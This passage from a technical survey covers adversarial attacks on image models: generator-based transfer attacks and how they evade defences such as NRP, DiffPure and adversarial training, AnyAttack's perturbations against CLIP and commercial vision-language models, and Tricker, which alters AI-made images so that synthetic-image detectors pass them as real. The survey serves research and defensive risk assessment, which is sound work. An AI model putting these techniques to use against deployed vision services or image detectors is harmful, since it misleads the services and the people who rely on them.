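| Pixel deflection | 2.7 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| Resizing and padding | 5.9 | 98.2 | 83.5 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 96.6 | 97.9 |
| HGD | 2.0 | 84.5 | 93.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 95.4 |
| NRP | 9.8 | 78.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 14.3 | 2.6 | 36.2 |
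| DiffPure | 8.3 | 13.1 | 16.8 | 62.0 | 28.9 | 20.0 | 37.4 |
| L∞ adversarial training | 22.2 | 22.1 | 21.7 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| L∞ training with feature denoising | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.2 | 22.6 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 21.3 |
| L2 adversarial training | 56.8 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 73.2 | 67.7 | 66.7 | 68.7 |

### Fixed pre-processing

The first three defences apply a simple operation to every image before classification. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. Pixel deflection replaces random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the result. Resizing and padding changes the image randomly, much as DI does during an attack.

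None of them helps much. For instance, rounding pixel values to four evenly spaced levels turns both 100 and 116 into 85, which erases a change of 16. But it turns 120 into 85 and 136 into 170, which makes a change of 16 about five times larger.

The test may also be harder on these defences than a transfer attack would be. PGD succeeds on every image against the first two defences, but on only 79.6% against an undefended DenseNet-121. The classifier those two defences protect is therefore probably ResNet-50, the surrogate that PGD attacked directly. Four of the five generators trained against ResNet-152, so their results involve transfer, but only within the ResNet family.

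### Purification networks

HGD and NRP are networks that learn to turn a perturbed image back into a clean one. HGD's training compares the cleaned image with the original at a classifier's intermediate layers. NRP's training compares both pixels and features, and uses examples from an attack that disrupts features.

HGD doesn't stop the generators at all. NRP stops most of them, even though plain PGD still succeeds against it on 78.9% of images. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to NRP's training on smooth perturbations, which are the kind the generators produce. A purifier such as NRP learns from its training examples which patterns to subtract, so it may leave an unfamiliar pattern in place. Gradient attacks such as DI produce fine noise, and NRP removes much less of it.

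Smoothness can't be the whole explanation. TTP blurs its perturbations, yet it gets past NRP more often than the other generators do. FIA disrupts features, as did the attack used to train NRP, and succeeds on 71.6% of images.

Three of NRP's error rates under attack are also lower than its error rate on clean images. After purification, the classifier mislabels 9.8% of clean images but only 3.9% of CDA's adversarial images. One possible reason is that NRP subtracts a perturbation even from clean images, which damages them.

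DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it, which should also remove the perturbation. This works well against PGD but not against CDA. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise can't erase the kind of pattern CDA produces.

A coarse pattern might survive because averaging over neighboring pixels reduces the noise but not the pattern. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and has a standard deviation of 40, its average over a 64-pixel patch has a standard deviation of 5. A perturbation that raises the whole patch by 16 still averages 16, while one that alternates between +16 and −16 averages zero. The coarse shift remains visible through the noise, so the diffusion model may treat it as part of the picture. CDA also uses nearly the whole perturbation budget at almost every pixel, which may be why it does so much better here than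 GAP.

The attacks in this benchmark did not adapt to the defences. An attacker would want a finer pattern against NRP and a coarser one against DiffPure. The attacker could also include a purifier in the generator's training, so that the loss rewards only what survives purification. NRP's low figures therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the defence.

### Adversarial training

The L∞ model in the table was trained on adversarial examples from 30 steps of PGD at a budget of 8. Even at twice that budget, CDA, the strongest generator against it, raises its error by only 3.8 percentage points. The version with feature denoising, which adds layers that filter the activations, does about as well.

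However, the L∞ model mislabels 22.2% of the clean images. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss of accuracy, because Zhao and colleagues chose images that four ordinary classifiers all label correctly. The L2 model resists attacks less well and mislabels more than half of the clean images.

A version of RFA that uses an L∞ adversarially trained surrogate succeeded against even the L∞ model on 62.0% of images. RFA searches separately for each image, but a generator trained against such a surrogate might benefit too. None of the five generators was trained this way.

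The term "adversarially trained" also covers much weaker victims. CDA did well against older Inception models trained with single-step attacks, but that is weak evidence of how well it does against a model trained with PGD.

### The 2026 benchmark disagrees about NRP

Wang and colleagues tested five defences at the same budget. One, randomised smoothing (RS), classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. DSVA is a newer generator attack built on vision transformers. The figures are untargeted success rates in per cent.

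| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40.6 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 58.5 | 13.3 |
| CDA | 42.1 | 94.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 32.5 |
| GAPF | 41.1 | 97.3 | 29.4 | 69.8 | 26.0 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 41.2 | 73.5 | 36.0 | 59.8 | 45.3 |
| DSVA | 42.5 | 72.7 | 33.2 | 15.3 | 46.9 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 93.2 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 75.3 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 98.1 | 69.4 | 92.5 | 88.9 |

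Adversarial training again limits the generators' success. Even weak attacks succeed about 40% of the time against adversarially trained classifiers, so most of these errors would probably occur without any attack. But DRA and OPS, both per-image attacks, succeed far more often than the generators.

NRP stopped most CDA and GAPF attacks in the earlier results, but most succeed in the newer ones. CDA's success rate rises from 3.9% to 70.8%, and GAPF's from 14.3% to 69.8%. MI-FGSM's rate, however, rises by only nine points, and DI's falls from 81.4% to 58.3%, even though the newer version of DI adds momentum.

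Wang and colleagues don't report which version of NRP they used, which classifier it protects or how many clean images that classifier mislabels. Zhao and colleagues used a small version with 1.2 million parameters. Versions trained on different perturbations could remove different patterns. The two studies may also have used different CDA and GAPF generators.

The choice of protected classifier may also matter. When Wang and colleagues attacked four convolutional surrogates at once, the basic attack succeeded on 93.8% of images against the classifier protected by NRP, but on only 32.2% against an undefended ViT. This suggests the protected classifier is one of the four surrogates or similar to one. CDA and GAPF fool all four almost every time, so their perturbations might still work after NRP weakens them. But DSVA also fools three of the four on about 90% of images, and NRP still stops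 it, so the choice of classifier can't fully explain the difference.

Most defences resist targeted attacks much more clearly. TTP succeeds on 1.8% of images against NRP and M3D on 3.5%, compared with averages of 52.3% and 76.0% on undefended convolutional victims. Neither exceeds 2% against adversarial training, randomised smoothing or DiffPure. Perhaps purification leaves enough of the perturbation to cause a misclassification but not enough to produce the target label. HGD is again the exception, as TTP succeeds on 57.8% of images against it and M3D on 80.2%.

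OPS seems to do far better than the generators in the targeted test, succeeding 36% to 49% of the time against the four defences that stop them, but it reaches only 19.7% against an undefended VGG-16. A defended classifier should not be easier to fool with a targeted attack than an undefended one, so the defence figures may count any wrong label as a success.

### DSVA: generators trained on self-supervised transformers

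Most generators train against a convolutional classifier and transfer poorly to transformers. Wu and colleagues built DSVA to attack features that transformers learn without labels. Its two surrogates are both ViTs. DINO learns by matching different views of the same image, and MAE learns by filling in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO to capture overall shape and MAE to capture local texture, so they expected a perturbation that disrupts both to transfer more widely.

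A transformer computes a query, a key and a value for every image patch. It compares each patch's query with the other patches' keys to decide how much of their values to take in. DSVA attacks DINO's keys $K$ and MAE's queries $Q$, and trains the generator to lower

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(K(x)\odot S,\ K(x^{adv})\odot S\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(Q(x)\odot S',\ Q(x^{adv})\odot S'\big)$$

$S$ and $S'$ are maps of the attention each surrogate gives to each patch of the clean image, and $\odot$ multiplies the features by these maps, so the loss concentrates on the patches that get the most attention. The second-to-last layer worked best, which is deeper than the middle layers that suit convolutional surrogates.

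The next table shows averages of the fooling rates that Wu and colleagues report at a budget of 10. ATT is a per-image attack designed for transformers. The adversarially trained victims are five Inception-type models and an EfficientNet.

| Attack | Surrogate | 6 convolutional | 5 transformers | 6 adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| CDA | ordinary ViT | 84.7 | 63.6 | 61.1 |
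| BIA | ordinary ViT | 34.5 | 13.2 | 23.0 |
| ATT | ordinary ViT | 51.7 | 53.0 | 42.7 |
| DSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 63.6 | 73.3 |

DSVA's lead over CDA on transformer victims disappears when CDA also trains against a transformer, so the surrogate's architecture seems to matter more for those victims than DSVA's loss or self-supervised features. DSVA still leads by 7 points on convolutional victims and 12 on adversarially trained ones, but it uses two surrogates and CDA uses one. With DINO or MAE as its only surrogate, DSVA does worse than CDA with the ordinary ViT on both convolutional and transformer victims.

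BIA's very poor performance on the same ViT suggests that a loss designed for convolutional features may not suit a transformer. Wu and colleagues found that attacking a layer's queries or keys worked better than attacking its whole output.

Generative attacks on defended models have been described as unexplored, but CDA's original paper had already tested several defended models of the same kind in 2019. In the 2026 benchmark, DSVA averages 53.0% on four undefended transformers, well below GAPF's 78.9%.

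### AnyAttack: a generator for vision-language models

Vision-language models take both images and text, and can describe a picture or judge whether a caption fits it. They have no fixed list of classes for an attacker to choose from, so *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker use any image as the target.

In this attack, CLIP's image encoder turns the target image into a list of 512 numbers, and the generator turns those numbers into a perturbation without receiving the clean image. The attacker can add the perturbation to any unrelated photograph, so each target image gets its own universal perturbation. If the target shows a dog, CLIP should respond to a perturbed landscape much as it does to the dog.

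Let $z_i$ be CLIP's output for target image $i$, and $z_i^{adv}$ its output for a random photograph with that target's perturbation added. For a batch of $n$ targets, training lowers

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau}}$$

The loss requires each perturbed photograph to resemble its own target more than the other perturbed photographs do. The temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 early in training, so the same gap in similarity satisfies the loss much more easily later on. For example, if a target has a similarity of 0.5 to its own perturbed photograph and 0.3 to another, the first similarity counts 1.2 times as much as the second when $\tau$ is 1 and 17 times as much when $\tau$ is 0.07.

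Zhang and colleagues trained the generator for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images from the web. Each step used 1,800 targets, and each perturbation was added to five photographs, for a total of about 4.7 billion perturbed images, nearly 400 times as many as for TGAF. They then fine-tuned the generator on smaller datasets, with two extra surrogates in some versions.

The table compares it with two per-image attacks at a budget of 16. The first two columns show how often, on average, a search returns the target's caption or image among its top results when the victims are two larger CLIP models. The last column shows accuracy on a test of whether a text matches the target image.

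| Attack | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 20.9 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| SASD-WS | 19.7 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| AnyAttack, CLIP surrogate only | 26.2 | 17.3 | 17.5 |
| AnyAttack, two extra surrogates | 35.9 | 33.7 | 44.8 |

With CLIP as its only surrogate, AnyAttack leads by about five points on one search task and two on the other, and loses to SASD-WS on matching. Most of its advantage comes from the extra surrogates. Training on web images still matters, because a generator trained from scratch on the smaller dataset did much worse.

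### Detectors of synthetic images

Generators can also attack classifiers that decide whether a picture is real or AI-made. Awad, Elhady and colleagues (2026), in *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks*, trained a network called Tricker to alter AI-made images so that a detector labels them as real. Its loss is

$$\alpha\, D_{KL}\big(q\,\|\,f(x^{adv})\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{RMSE}(x, x^{adv})$$

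where $q$ gives "real" a probability of 1. The first term then equals the cross-entropy for the label "real". The second penalises the typical change to a colour value, so Tricker, like the early ATNs, has no fixed perturbation budget.

Each pairing of one of the four detectors with one of the five image generators has its own Tricker, trained on only 4,000 images. The table gives recall, the share of AI-made images that the detector still catches, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. MIG and MuMoDIG are per-image attacks with a budget of 16.

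| Attack | Same detector | Unseen detectors | Unseen detectors, after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 90.4 | 55.1 |
| Tricker | 0.7 | 68.0 | 54.8 |
| MIG | 1.6 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| MuMoDIG | 0.4 | 51.1 | 45.8 |

Tricker almost completely defeats the detector it was trained against, but both per-image attacks transfer better to other detectors. Saving an unaltered image as a JPEG at quality 75 fools the detectors more often than Tricker's transfer attack does. After that compression, Tricker lowers recall on unseen detectors by only 0.3 points more than compression alone.

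Detectors vary widely around these averages. A Tricker trained against the detector RINE leaves GramNet with a recall of 6.2%, even on images from generators Tricker never trained on. When Tricker is trained against GramNet instead, RINE's recall is still 96.4%. Changing the source of the images matters less. If the detector stays the same, Tricker usually still works on images from a generator it hasn't seen.

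Tricker changes the images less noticeably than the other two attacks, as measured by LPIPS, and takes 13 milliseconds per image. Awad and colleagues calculate that its total time, including training, falls below MIG's after 608 to 7,956 images, depending on the detector.

### Deployed services

Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens to an image on its way to a real service. Wang and colleagues note that several studies never save their adversarial examples as ordinary image files, although a real attacker would have to. Compression alone can weaken an attack. When Tricker attacked the detector it had trained on, JPEG compression raised the detector's recall from 0.7% to 32.2%.

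*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) is a large-scale empirical study of transfer attacks in real computer vision settings. The generator tests on Google Cloud Vision used only 100 to 500 images per attack. GAPF's untargeted attacks transferred well to the service, but M3D's targeted attacks succeeded far less often there than in the laboratory.

AnyAttack's test on commercial models was also small, with 100 target images. Zhang and colleagues asked two models whether the target's caption was relevant to the perturbed photograph, and counted "partially relevant" as a success. The attack succeeded for 31% of targets with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini. The weakest attacks scored between 0% and 2%, so the models rarely gave that answer when an attack had little effect. SASD-WS reached 28% on GPT-4o mini, and its difference from AnyAttack there could be chance, but it reached only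 5% on Gemini. Both models date from 2024, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Real attackers may also have options that a transfer test rules out. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 black-box attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker who can query the service can refine a transferred example or use the service's answers to improve the surrogate. For such an attacker, a transfer rate measured without queries would understate the risk. Suya, Suri and colleagues consider attacking without queries the hardest setting, but a realistic one when the attacker cannot access the victim's system.

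A company estimating its risk can't test every surrogate an attacker might use. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes choosing some surrogates that closely resemble the company's model (CKA above about 0.55) and some that don't (CKA below about 0.35), then estimating the overall risk by regression. Cox and Bunzel haven't tested the procedure on a deployed system.

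The company would also need to measure how well each surrogate's attacks transfer to its own model, because similarity alone would not show when attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, as they do between RINE and GramNet.
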